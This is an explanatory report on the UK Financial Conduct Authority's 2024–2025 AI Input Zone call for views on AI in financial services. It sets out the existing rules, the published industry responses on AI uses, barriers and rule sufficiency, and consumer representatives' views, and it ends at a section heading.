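# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Input Zone consultation, 2024–2025

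## What the FCA asked, and why

The AI Input Zone was an online questionnaire about artificial intelligence in UK financial services. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, opened it in November 2024 and took responses until 31 January 2025. Anyone with an interest could answer. The FCA wanted to know what organisations were doing or planning to do with AI, what held them back, whether the existing financial rules were good enough, and what it should change. The FCA described the questionnaire on its *AI Input Zone* page as part of a wider effort to gather evidence that would help shape its future approach to regulation.

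The Input Zone matters mainly because the FCA used it to ask publicly whether its existing rules were enough for AI. The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI and applies the rules it already has for everything else. It has since run further rounds, one aimed at small firms and one on good and poor practice, the latter recorded in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA AI Input Zone re-opens* (2026). In July 2026 it also published the Mills Review, its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026).

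### The rules already in place

The FCA's rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply in the same way whatever tools a firm uses and do not usually require or forbid any particular technology. They are also largely outcomes-based, so the FCA sets the results that firms must achieve and leaves them to choose the method. The FCA's 25-page *AI Update*, published in April 2024, explains how this approach applies to AI. It relies heavily on two sets of rules, which respondents to the Input Zone repeatedly mentioned.

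The first is the Consumer Duty, in force for new and existing products since July 2023. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers by acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA gave the example of a firm that uses AI to assess risk. Some customers will do better than others, and some might be shut out of the market. If the system embeds or amplifies bias, so that some groups get worse results, the firm may be failing to act in good faith unless it can justify the difference objectively. The firm's board must also review evidence of whether customers are getting good outcomes at least once a year, and the FCA suggested that this review might cover AI.

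The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes named senior people answerable for their areas of a firm. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control. The regime has no specific senior manager role for AI. But in banks, insurers and firms the FCA classes as "Enhanced", every activity must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, so the FCA reasoned that someone is already responsible for any use of AI in those firms. That requirement does not apply to "Core" and "Limited Scope" firms, although their senior managers still have statements of responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps.

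Both regimes leave much to interpretation. A manager who buys a model from an outside supplier has to work out what "reasonable steps" means for a system the firm did not build and may not fully understand. Firms had raised this difficulty with the FCA well before the Input Zone opened.

### What the FCA had already concluded

The FCA had asked much the same thing two years earlier in *DP5/22*, a discussion paper it issued with the Bank of England on 11 October 2022. In the foreword, officials from both bodies wrote that one of the most significant questions was whether regulators could manage AI by clarifying the existing framework or needed a new approach. They leaned towards clarification, writing that because so many existing rules were already relevant to AI, their approach was largely limited to clarifying how those rules applied and addressing any gaps.

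The Bank of England and the FCA took comments until 10 February 2023 and published a summary on 26 October 2023, as the Bank's *FS2/23* (2023) and the FCA's *FS23/6* (2023). Of the 54 responses, almost a quarter came from industry bodies and a further fifth from banks. Most respondents favoured a technology-neutral, outcomes-based approach. Most thought that a regulatory definition of AI would not help, and most saw no need for a new senior-manager responsibility dedicated to AI. They wanted help applying the existing rules. A majority would have welcomed guidance on "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR, provided it was practical, and several asked how to interpret the Consumer Duty when judging whether a model is fair.

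The two regulators cautioned that the summary contained no policy proposals or signals of future ones, and that they had used their own judgement to group the answers into themes.

Six months later, in the AI Update of April 2024, the FCA stated its own position, which was that the existing framework covers firms' use of technology, including AI. One of its main arguments was that many AI risks are not unique to AI, so existing frameworks can deal with them. The FCA had by then consulted once on whether its rules were adequate, and was mostly told that they were. In 2023 it and the Bank had reported respondents' views in nearly the same words that the AI Update used for this argument.

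The FCA said it would keep watching and might consider "future regulatory adaptations if needed". Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, went a little further in the foreword, writing that regulation "will have to adapt as well", perhaps with more attention to testing models and explaining their results.

The FCA published its outcomes-based approach to AI about seven months before the Input Zone questionnaire opened, so the approach cannot have originated with respondents. Respondents could still have persuaded the FCA to keep it, drop it or add to it.

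The FCA stated its view before the consultation closed. In a letter to the government about economic growth, the FCA (2025) listed avoiding additional regulations for AI "by relying on existing frameworks" among the things it "already planned" to do that year. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority responds to Government call for regulators* (2025) dates the letter to 16 January 2025, when the Input Zone had fifteen days left. The FCA may have received some responses by then, but it cannot have considered them all.

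Later accounts are unclear about the order of events. In a speech on 9 June 2025, *Supercharging the digital sandbox*, Rusu (2025) said of a workshop held that January that "this engagement formed our outcome-based approach to AI regulation". The approach predates the workshop, so "confirmed" would fit the dates better than "formed".

### The AI Lab and the opening date

The Input Zone belonged to a larger programme, the AI Lab. Rusu (2024), in *Ten years of FCA innovation*, announced the Lab on 17 October 2024 at an event marking a decade of the FCA's services for innovative firms. The aim was to help firms past the difficulties they meet in building and using AI, and to give the FCA a practical understanding of what they were doing with it. The Lab had four parts:

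- The AI Spotlight, in which firms show real projects.
- The AI Sprint, a two-day workshop in January 2025 that drew 115 participants, according to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary* (2025).
- The Supercharged Sandbox, a testing environment with more computing power and richer data than the FCA's existing one.
- The AI Input Zone.

Organisations had to apply for the first three. Anyone could respond to the Input Zone, so it was the easiest way for a small firm, a consumer group or an academic to give the FCA their views on AI.

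The FCA launched the Lab in October 2024. The speech announcing it is dated that month, and in a bulletin to firms the same month the FCA called the Lab "newly launched" and invited applications to the Spotlight. Rusu (2025) also gave the October date on 1 July, in *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities*, but in her June 2025 speech, three weeks earlier, she had said that the FCA launched the Lab "in January". She probably gave that month because the Lab held its first public events in January 2025, with the Spotlight's showcase on the 28th and the Sprint on the 29th and 30th.

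Sources also differ by a day on when the questionnaire opened. Rusu had promised in October that it would open "next month". Norton Rose Fulbright's *FCA invites views through new AI Input Zone* (2024) gives the date as 5 November. But A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Seeks Views on Use of AI* (2024), dated 4 November, already describes the questionnaire as launched and lists its subjects. MLex's *UK finance watchdog seeks industry insight on future AI regulation* (2024), timestamped 12:47 the same day, also reports that the FCA was seeking industry's views on its framework. The better-supported date is therefore 4 November. Respondents had a little under three months, including Christmas, compared with four months for the 2022 discussion paper.

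### The four questions

The wording of the questions comes from Whittaker's *FCA seeks stakeholders' views about current and future uses of AI*, a law firm's notice from the time.

The FCA first asked which AI use cases (specific tasks for AI) an organisation was "considering or exploring", and then what transformative use cases would look like in the next 5 to 10 years. Respondents could answer the first part with plans and pilots as well as working systems, so a use named in a response may never have reached a customer. Answers to the second part are forecasts, which are useful for learning where firms expect to spend money and what the FCA may have to supervise. But companies that sell AI have a reason to forecast boldly, and nobody can check the answers until the 2030s.

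The FCA next asked about any barriers to adopting those use cases, now or in future. The question was not limited to regulation, so respondents could also mention cost, skills, poor data or old computer systems. A good answer can show how an obstacle works, such as which rule stops which project and at what stage, but not how common the obstacle is. It also cannot easily separate what the law forbids from what a cautious compliance department will not risk, and those two problems need different remedies.

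**Sufficiency.** The third question was whether current financial services regulation is sufficient "to support firms to embrace the benefits of AI" safely and responsibly, or whether it needs to evolve. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA had instead asked whether existing requirements were sufficient to address the risks and harms associated with AI. Rules that leave firms free to adopt AI may still leave customers exposed. The 2022 paper also included a question on how AI might affect people with protected characteristics, such as race or disability, but none of the four Input Zone questions covered this. A consumer group could still raise such harms, unprompted, under the words "safe and responsible".

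The word "evolve" is also vague. One respondent might take it to mean adding new rules, another deleting old ones, and a third explaining the existing rules better. The FCA would learn very little from a tally of yes and no answers without the reasons behind them.

In its fourth and last question, the FCA asked what specific changes or additions to the regime, or what areas of further clarification or guidance, respondents thought necessary. Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how existing rules apply, so respondents could request it and still think the rules themselves sufficient, as many had in 2023. The answers to the third and fourth questions therefore need to be read together. Respondents had no common text to comment on, so their answers to the fourth cannot serve as a test of any one proposal. One firm's suggestion went to the FCA without the objections that a competitor or a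 consumer body might have made to it.

### How to respond, and what became public

The FCA preferred responses through its online form but also accepted them by email or by post to its London office. The form asked respondents in what capacity they were responding, what type of organisation they belonged to and which sector they were in, so the FCA could sort at least the form responses by kind of respondent.

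The FCA said that it "may decide to publish" information about the responses. Respondents could ask it to keep their participation, their answers or both out of the public domain, by ticking a box on the form or by saying so clearly in a letter or email. The standard confidentiality notice at the foot of an email did not count. Even if a respondent asked for confidentiality, the FCA might have a legal duty to disclose material under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A firm considering whether to describe an unreleased product, or to admit that it was unsure whether its system complied with the rules, had reason to hold back, because its regulator would see the answer and there was a small chance that the public would too.

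### An open call as evidence

Some respondents, including the futures-industry association FIA (2025), called the exercise a "consultation", and in the everyday sense it was one. On its page, the FCA said only that it was seeking views. In financial regulation, a formal consultation usually means that the regulator publishes proposed rules and asks for comments on them. For buy-now-pay-later lending, for example, the FCA said in its October 2024 bulletin that it would publish proposed rules, consider feedback and carry out a cost-benefit analysis before finalising them, then give firms a short time to prepare. The Input Zone came before any draft rules, so the FCA had no particular proposal to defend or amend at the end.

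The AI Input Zone was an open call rather than a representative survey, so respondents chose themselves. In a representative survey, the researcher decides whom to ask, puts the same questions to everyone and can estimate how far the answers hold for those who were not asked. Firms with policy staff are more likely to respond to an open call than firms without, as are people with a grievance or a product to sell. A trade association's response may represent hundreds of members, but it counts as one response, the same as a single start-up's.

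Taylor Wessing's *FCA's AI Input Zone kicks off* (2024) reports the launch alongside results from the third Bank of England and FCA survey on AI, from the same month. In that survey, 75% of respondents were already using AI, as were 95% of those in insurance and 57% of financial market infrastructures, the bodies that run systems such as clearing and settlement. Data protection and privacy were cited as a regulatory constraint by 33% of respondents, the Consumer Duty by 23% and other FCA rules by 20%. The Input Zone could not produce figures like these, but it let firms explain why they found the Consumer Duty a constraint and what they wanted the FCA to do about it. It could do little about data protection, the most cited constraint, because the Information Commissioner's Office, not the FCA, oversees that law.

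Even a self-selected exercise is easier to judge when the organiser gives the number of responses, as the Bank and the FCA did in 2023. In July 2025, Rusu said that a separate FCA paper on testing AI in live markets had received "exactly 70" responses. She gave no figure for the Input Zone in either of her speeches that summer, though she described its feedback in the first. Without a figure, readers cannot tell how many organisations raised a theme that the FCA attributes to "respondents".

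## What respondents said about uses of AI and barriers to adoption

Three responses to the Input Zone are public because the organisations that wrote them posted them online. One is a joint response from two futures-industry associations, one is from a bond-market association, and one is from a company that sells software for catching financial crime.

### Who the respondents were

The Futures Industry Association (FIA) represents firms that trade, clear and run markets in futures, options and similar contracts. Its members come from about 50 countries and include exchanges, clearing houses and technology vendors. Its partner, the European Principal Traders Association (FIA EPTA), represents independent market makers, which keep markets liquid by standing ready to buy and sell. Their joint *Response to the Financial Conduct Authority’s Artificial Intelligence Input Zone* gives a general view,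 which the two associations attributed to their broad membership. It names no projects and reports no measured results. The associations asked policymakers to treat the barriers they listed as ordinary technology risk, which their members already know how to manage. Those members would have to comply with any new rules, so the associations had a reason to present AI's risks as familiar.

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA) represents the bond markets and has around 620 members, including bond issuers, banks, fund managers, insurers, law firms and central banks. Only part of one working group contributed to its *Response to FCA consultation on current and future uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and ICMA described their feedback as initial findings. It also encouraged its members to respond separately. If they did, the FCA has views from bond-market firms that the public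 cannot read, and it may have received some of those views twice.

Napier AI sells software for detecting financial crime. Its response is the most technical of the three and the closest to marketing, because it describes difficulties faced by the company's potential customers.

No individual bank, insurer, consumer organisation or academic is known to have published a response. Banks contributed to ICMA's response, but no one represented consumers in any of the three published responses. The FCA did hear from academics and consumer representatives in some form, because both groups attended the AI Sprint. It summarised feedback from that event together with the Input Zone responses.

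Consumer bodies have since published responses to a different exercise, the Mills Review of 2026. Citizens Advice told the FCA that predictive models could embed systemic discrimination in decisions and that consumers had few ways to seek redress. The consumer group Which? also responded, in *The FCA's consultation on AI in retail financial services*. On the industry side, TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* draws on interviews with and written submissions from retail banks, insurers, wealth managers and others. These later documents are not evidence of what anyone told the FCA in January 2025, but they suggest that the three public responses from that time lack any account of AI from the customer's side.

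### What they used AI for

FIA and FIA EPTA expected the benefits of AI to come in stages, but gave no dates. In the short term they expected the most benefit in customer service, coding and operational efficiency, with chatbots helping employees answer customers' questions. In the medium term they expected benefits in risk management and fraud detection, through real-time monitoring and more accurate credit scoring. In the long term they expected new tools to reduce current concerns about generative AI and make further uses viable. They did not specify those uses, but they cited a June 2024 survey by FIA and Acuiti of more than 100 firms active in Europe, which pointed to portfolio and collateral management as longer-term possibilities.

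The order is loose. Elsewhere in the response, the associations list fraud detection among firms' current uses of AI, so the medium-term entry must mean better fraud detection. Their other examples are mostly office work, such as extracting data from documents, summarising research reports, turning technical requirements into draft code, and searching emails and voice calls for anomalies. They said that early uses tend to be invisible to customers, and that a firm will choose AI only if it beats the existing method on factors such as speed, accuracy, cost and security.

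ICMA said many of its members have long used machine learning for algorithmic trading, for predicting bond prices and interest rates, and for measuring market sentiment, but that generative AI was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. It asked the FCA to distinguish between the two, especially if it meant to use the feedback to shape its regulatory approach. The distinction matters because a firm can truthfully report years of trouble-free AI use based only on older techniques, and a regulator could easily take this as reassurance about generative AI.

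ICMA's main example of a "transformative" use was AI that finds the relevant terms of a bond in long legal documents and records them under ICMA's Bond Data Taxonomy, a standard set of labels for bond information. Members of its working group had built prototypes of this. ICMA said this use could prevent settlement fails (trades that do not complete on time) and help firms manage their cash. It called such uses transformative because they apply existing AI to a process that nobody had changed before. It also described firms using AI to track their obligations under several countries' rules, and language models that let staff without technical training query large datasets.

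Napier AI said its software screens customers and payments and monitors transactions for signs of financial crime, using techniques ranging from simple regression to large language models. The company tests these models continuously, partly on synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. It recreates a known pattern of criminal activity without any real customer's details, spreads it through a dataset and checks that the models learn the right pattern. It warned that pre-trained models will miss new kinds of crime, so people must keep looking for them. It also predicted, without giving evidence, that quantum machine learning might become normal in finance and among sophisticated criminals in the next 5 to 10 years.

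The two regulators' November 2024 survey, published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), provides a partial check on these accounts. It covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Of the firms surveyed, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up only 17% of use cases, while gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many small decision trees, made up 32%. ICMA's distinction therefore fits the wider industry well. The most common uses were improving internal processes (41% of firms), cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%), which also fits FIA's remark about early uses.

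Those figures describe late 2024, and the regulators have since published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part, 86% were using AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years. The survey was also open to all firms (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so keen users of AI may have been more likely to respond. Even so, generative AI has clearly moved well past proof of concept.

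The 2026 results can also be compared with FIA's short-term forecast. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks with some independence. Productivity and coding agents were the most common, and only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications. The associations seem to have been right about coding but to have expected customer service uses too soon, although the 16% may not include chatbots that help staff.

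### Data, skills, cost and old systems

All three responses include practical obstacles that would exist under almost any set of financial rules.

Problems with data can stop an AI project before anyone builds a model. FIA and FIA EPTA listed the work of finding data, checking its quality and cleaning it, but said their members have enough internal data for now, so their difficulty is apparently preparing data, not a shortage of it. Napier AI did describe a shortage at small institutions, which have fewer customers and less thorough systems for collecting information. Some insurers also lack data, whatever their size. At roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, separately from the Input Zone, participants said that an insurer may hear from a customer only at the annual renewal or when there is a claim. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables*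 (2026) gives this as a reason why highly personalised insurance had limited near-term prospects in some areas.

Firms also struggle to find people who understand both the technology and the business. Napier wanted data scientists who know how money laundering works, because they have to tune the system and explain it when a regulator asks. ICMA said ordinary staff may need training to write prompts that produce useful research. It has expanded its own AI courses to meet this need, so it has a small commercial interest in saying so.

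Adopting AI costs more than the purchase price. ICMA said that even an "off the shelf" model may need adapting to the business and continuing supervision, so a firm that can afford to buy a model may not be able to afford to run it. FIA and FIA EPTA worried that smaller institutions would settle for smaller, cheaper language models and get less reliable output. Old computer systems add to the cost because a firm may have to upgrade or replace them before a new tool will work with them.

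Napier and ICMA disagreed somewhat about small firms, and neither gave figures. Napier described them as short of money, data and expertise. ICMA agreed that firms with fewer resources may struggle, but added that many smaller firms are investing in AI and using it effectively.

### Models that fail a firm's own tests

ICMA gave the most useful answer on barriers. It described the steps by which a generative model can fail inside a firm, though it did not name a case.

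Suppose a bank wants a language model to summarise research for its bond traders. The bank's internal risk framework requires the project team to show why and how the model reaches its conclusions before anyone may rely on them. The bank's reviewers find that the model sometimes hallucinates, or produces false statements. The team often cannot explain why a particular error occurred, and it cannot promise to prevent the next one. The model fails the bank's test and the project stops, even though the FCA has not refused anything and no FCA rule forbids the model.

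ICMA said that this was mainly a barrier to future uses, since existing applications had long operated under such frameworks. It also said that the test itself was hard to staff. Some newer techniques draw on several disciplines, so one person may not have the expertise to assess them, and firms find it hard to keep a team of specialists together when demand for them is high.

Some of the barriers that firms report are their own controls, but these are partly connected to regulation. At the Bank of England's roundtables, participants said that risk functions, the staff who check the work of the business teams, were still cautious about AI and that this could delay projects. They suggested that these staff lacked AI expertise and wanted to be able to demonstrate fully that the firm was meeting supervisors' expectations. A firm may therefore delay a project because of how it reads the rules,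 even if the rules would have allowed it.

Several roundtable participants thought that tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer workable for complex AI, and that firms should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. ICMA similarly thought that firms using generative AI would have to reconsider what counts as success and keep people overseeing the results. One objection is that a firm that relaxes its standards for accepting a model knows the model will sometimes be wrong. Roundtable participants did not agree on whether the present level of caution was too high.

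Napier AI gave a reason to keep some form of explanation, warning of "Type III" errors, in which a system gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A model might correctly flag a money launderer because of an irrelevant detail in the account. It would pass an accuracy test on that case but miss a launderer whose account lacked that detail.

### Suppliers and concentration

A firm that buys a model depends on the vendor to explain it. FIA and FIA EPTA listed risks from outside vendors, the only item on their list that they said existing rules might not cover. They also listed concentration, where only a few companies can supply what a firm needs, especially for a specialised use. The firm then has little power to demand information or switch suppliers.

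In the 2024 survey, a third of use cases were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named suppliers of models accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. At the 2025 roundtables, participants said contract negotiations were slow because some AI suppliers were unfamiliar with regulated firms' compliance needs.

This barrier has probably become more important since the Input Zone closed. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the 2026 survey that outside suppliers now provide more than half of the systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they buy, compared with 77% for the AI they build. Respondents cited information security and resilience (40%) and limited transparency (34%) as major constraints on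 third-party AI. More than half said they had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, which is close to the problem in ICMA's example.

### Data protection, copyright and national rules

FIA and FIA EPTA listed data protection as a barrier, mainly because a firm that uses AI to check customers or hire staff must avoid biased or unfair treatment. Several roundtable participants said that Data Protection Impact Assessments held up deployment. In certain situations, the law requires firms to complete these formal studies of the risks to people whose data they use.

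The associations' comments on copyright were mostly questions. They asked whether a firm infringes someone's rights when it trains a model further on data that the original developer used, and who owns the model's output. The answers may differ between countries, and a firm that cannot get them may reasonably delay adopting AI.

The associations listed differing national rules first. A firm that builds one AI system for several countries has to satisfy the regulators in each. Napier said that global companies may end up following the strictest country's rules everywhere, which takes time and money. Roundtable participants made a similar complaint and added that some countries' rules on where data must be stored could stop a firm from using one system across borders.

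### How common the barriers were

The 2024 survey shows how many firms faced each constraint that the Bank of England reported in detail. The last column is the sum of the three before it.

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regulatory* | | | | |
| Data protection and privacy | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
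| Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |
| *Non-regulatory* | | | | |
| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Lack of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

The 33% often quoted for data protection measures something narrower, the share of firms that objected to a high regulatory burden in that area.

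More firms reported each of the three non-regulatory constraints than any regulatory one, and a lack of skills was the most likely to be a large constraint. This supports ICMA's emphasis on expertise and explainability. Cost and old systems were not in the top three, although Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, which discusses a later global survey, lists old infrastructure, data and skills among the persistent difficulties.

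The survey also gives some support to the concern about copyright. Intellectual property was the area where firms most often complained of unclear regulation, at 18%. The survey gives less support to the complaint about differing national rules. Only 5% of firms reported a lack of alignment between UK and international regulation as a problem in data protection, the one area for which the Bank gave a figure. The difference may arise because FIA, FIA EPTA and Napier were writing about firms that operate across borders, while the largest group in the survey was UK banks.

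## Whether respondents thought the current rules were enough

None of the organisations with published responses asked the FCA to scrap its technology-neutral framework. FIA and FIA EPTA wanted the FCA to keep it unchanged, ICMA wanted the FCA to show how it applies to AI, and Napier AI wanted extra requirements.

An invented case makes the three easier to compare. A bank uses a language model bought from an outside supplier to answer customers' questions. A customer who is short of money asks whether she can skip a loan payment. She skips one after reading the model's incorrect answer that this will not affect her credit record. The bank already has duties here, although none of them mentions language models. The Consumer Duty requires the bank to avoid foreseeable harm, and Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* also lists FCA rules on risk controls, outsourcing, operational resilience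 and complaints as relevant.

### FIA and FIA EPTA: leave the rules alone

FIA and its partner gave the most direct answer to the third question. They considered current regulation sufficient and were "keen to avoid publication of vertical AI regulation", meaning rules on AI written for a single sector such as finance. They feared that a general rule and an AI rule would govern the same conduct, so that a firm would have to comply with both and work out what to do where they differed. The associations thought the UK's market rules and data protection law already provided the necessary controls. They also counted a government consultation on copyright and AI among those controls, although a consultation is not binding.

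Their best example is algorithmic trading, where a new rule against market abuse by AI would mostly repeat existing law. Suppose a trading program learns that it can move a price by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone trades. This is market abuse whether a person or a program places the orders, because they give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. Surveillance tools screen for suspicious patterns from either source. Firms must also ensure that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly markets, for instance by all withdrawing at once when trading is under stress.

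AI trading supports the associations' conclusion less than they suggested, because it is well covered partly thanks to rules that regulators wrote for algorithmic trading specifically. UK Finance, a banking trade body, pointed to "a suite of rules" on how firms should govern such trading in its *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (2025), written for a separate inquiry. The response also lists the controls that firms put around automated trading, including checks before each trade, kill switches, annual validation and user training.

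There is no comparable set of rules for the bank's assistant. Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* notes that the FCA's framework does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI, and that the FCA refers firms to the Consumer Duty instead. A retail bank may well find only broad duties in rules that a futures trader considers complete.

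The associations also left open the possibility of later changes. They wrote that surveillance tools "may need further adaptation" as AI trading spreads, and that guidance for the financial sector was not required "at this stage". They expected dialogue with regulators and trials in regulatory sandboxes to show whether gaps exist. They had also said that existing rules might not manage risks from outside vendors.

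The two associations did not develop this answer for the FCA either. They had already given the European Commission nearly the same paragraph in FIA's *EC Targeted Consultation on AI in the Financial Sector* (2024), citing EU laws instead of UK ones. The answer could be right for both the EU and the UK, because much of the UK's market regulation began as EU law. But it reads as the associations' settled policy, and the FCA could learn little from it about its own rules specifically.

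Respondents wanted public policy to encourage firms to share data voluntarily, especially to catch fraud and money laundering, with safeguards for privacy and competition.

### ICMA: show how the rules apply

ICMA agreed that much of the industry's AI had operated successfully under existing rules. It accepted that some new uses might create problems those rules do not cover, though it named none, and it wanted the regime to be flexible enough to address these without duplicating rules. It mostly asked for explanations.

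ICMA complained that regulation does not always define AI, which makes it hard for firms to know what is in scope. The bank's new language model is clearly AI, but its older assistant, which matches keywords to stock answers, may not be. A legal definition could settle this but might soon go out of date, and most respondents to the 2022 discussion paper did not want one. ICMA suggested that the FCA publish examples of the rules applied to real uses, so that firms could reason from the closest one. An example for the bank might cover how it tested answers about missed payments and when it passed customers to a human.

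ICMA also wanted to know who in a firm is responsible for the risks of a new use. At the bank, the head of customer service runs the helpline, the chief information officer bought the model and the chief risk officer approved it. ICMA said that firms do assign responsibility, but in different ways, and that they cannot tell whether their arrangements will satisfy regulators later. In 2023 the Bank of England reported that respondents thought firms' governance structures and the SM&CR were sufficient for AI risks. The two views are compatible, because a firm can accept the regime and still not know which manager the FCA would hold to account.

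ICMA also made a request about firms that operate in financial markets on what it called a "quasi-level", outside the regulators' rulebooks. These firms may skip safeguards that banks apply if they believe the rules do not cover them, which ICMA saw as a possible risk to the industry's stability. Published examples could correct a firm that has misread its status, but the FCA could not use them to extend the rules to firms that are outside, because legislation sets the boundary. ICMA's concern may be sound, but its members would also benefit if their less regulated competitors had to bear the same costs.

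ICMA said that firms could struggle to understand how the frameworks interact, particularly when data protection and cybersecurity law also apply. Its own response lists DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, as both a current and an upcoming framework.

### Napier AI: set minimum standards

Napier AI did not answer the third question with a yes or a no. It used the space to ask for shared resources, above all an open dataset of known money-laundering patterns, without personal details, on which firms could train their models. Its proposals for the rules came under the fourth question:

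- clearer guidance on the minimum standards a model must meet, through regulatory guardrails or an existing framework such as the AI guidelines of the IEEE, an engineering body
- regular audits to ensure that end users can have a model's outcomes explained to them
- minimum qualifications for data scientists in regulated firms
- a uniform international standard

The company based its argument on what is at stake in its own field. A model trained on unrepresentative data can flag innocent people, who may then have their accounts frozen or be refused loans. They did not choose the model and cannot inspect it, so there is a case for not letting each firm decide what is good enough.

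Napier would also profit from its proposals. A bank that must prove its models meet a standard has more reason to buy from a specialist, a public dataset would lower Napier's costs, and a single international standard would let it sell the same product everywhere. This interest is a reason to check the proposals carefully, but they could still be right.

Minimum standards would reduce duplicated work. Without them, twenty banks that buy the same model each have to decide alone what to test, and a small bank may not have anyone who knows. But a model's quality depends on what it is used for. If a standard required 99% accuracy, a bank's assistant that answered 100,000 questions a month could pass with 1,000 wrong answers. Wrong answers about branch opening hours would do little harm, but wrong answers about missed payments could cost many customers money. The FCA would therefore need a standard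 for each important use, and the result would resemble ICMA's worked examples with numbers added.

There is a good case for audits, since an accuracy test can miss a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. But much depends on how "explainable" is defined. The bank could not use a language model at all if it had to explain how the model chose each word, whereas an auditor could fairly easily check that it had shown the customer the passage in her loan agreement that the answer was based on.

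The proposal on qualifications is the weakest. The engineers who built the bank's model work for the supplier, not in a regulated institution. Napier itself stressed that data scientists need to know how financial crime works, which a general data science qualification would not prove. The requirement would also affect small institutions most, because Napier says they already lack such people, and it would push them towards vendors.

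Like Napier, FIA and FIA EPTA asked for a globally harmonised approach, but the two associations mainly wanted to avoid extra rules, while Napier wanted one set of rules for everyone. ICMA urged the FCA to take account of the new US administration's opposition to AI regulation. That opposition made a demanding global standard unlikely in early 2025.

### What consumer representatives told the FCA

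The best record of consumer views from the period comes from the Financial Services Consumer Panel, an independent statutory body that advises the FCA on behalf of consumers and small businesses. Its *Annual Report 2024/2025* covers the year to March 2025. The Panel took part in the AI Sprint in January 2025 with other consumer groups, but it is not known whether it also responded to the Input Zone.

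Much like ICMA, the Panel mainly encouraged the FCA to give firms clear guidance on how existing rules apply to new technology. It also called for clearer governance standards, so that those rules are mapped to AI and "comprehensively cover" it. This went further than ICMA's request, because the FCA would have to fill any gaps the mapping showed.

It also wanted the FCA to test new technologies with consumers in its sandboxes, which none of the three published respondents had asked for. A bank's engineers can check whether an answer matches the loan agreement, but they are less likely to notice that a worried customer reads a correct answer as permission to stop paying.

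The Panel also commented on the Consumer Duty. These remarks were not about AI, but they bear on it because the FCA relies so heavily on the Duty. The Panel noted that new rules had become shorter since the Duty began, because the FCA now treats the Duty as covering much that it used to spell out. It urged the FCA to be realistic about what the Duty can deliver. When members visited four firms, they found wide differences in how the firms measured their compliance and its effect on customers, and the Panel asked the FCA to publish examples of best practice. Four firms is a tiny sample, but if firms measure good outcomes so differently for ordinary products, they will probably do so for AI too.

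The Panel was warier than Napier of synthetic data. In May 2024 it told the FCA's expert group on synthetic data that such data could help with privacy, bias and scarce data, but could also produce unreliable results, privacy breaches and new bias if firms managed it badly. Napier presented synthetic data mainly as protection against bias, and warned instead about anonymised real data, which someone might use to work out a customer's identity.

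Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* reports that discussions at the Sprint covered what to tell customers about AI models and how to manage bias and the effects on vulnerable people. The FCA did not attribute any point in its summary to a particular group, so it is unclear which of these topics the consumer representatives raised or what they wanted done.

### Missing rules or unclear ones

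Some of the bank's questions are about how to apply the existing rules, and can be answered by interpreting them. A false answer about missed payments is almost certainly a foreseeable harm, since language models are known to make things up. It is harder to determine how much testing the bank should do before launch. It has to take reasonable steps and deliver good outcomes, but no rule specifies an amount of testing, so it must guess.

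Other questions come closer to showing a gap in the rules. For example, a supplier may refuse to tell the bank what data it used to train the model. The FCA can require the bank to manage its outsourcing properly, but that does not oblige the supplier to answer.

Most of the evidence from the period concerns how the existing rules apply. Sprint participants stressed that firms need to understand this, but they also suggested places where the FCA could "clarify, or build on" its requirements, which could mean either explaining the rules or adding to them. In early 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee found that firms still had "little practical clarity", as Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished as LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), also describes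 firms as pleased that the FCA planned no AI-specific rules but unsure how the existing ones apply in new situations.

This supports ICMA's view on the need for guidance over that of FIA and FIA EPTA, at least outside the markets where the associations' members trade. It gives less support to Napier's call for new standards, except where a supplier is involved.

### Whether guidance hardens into prescription

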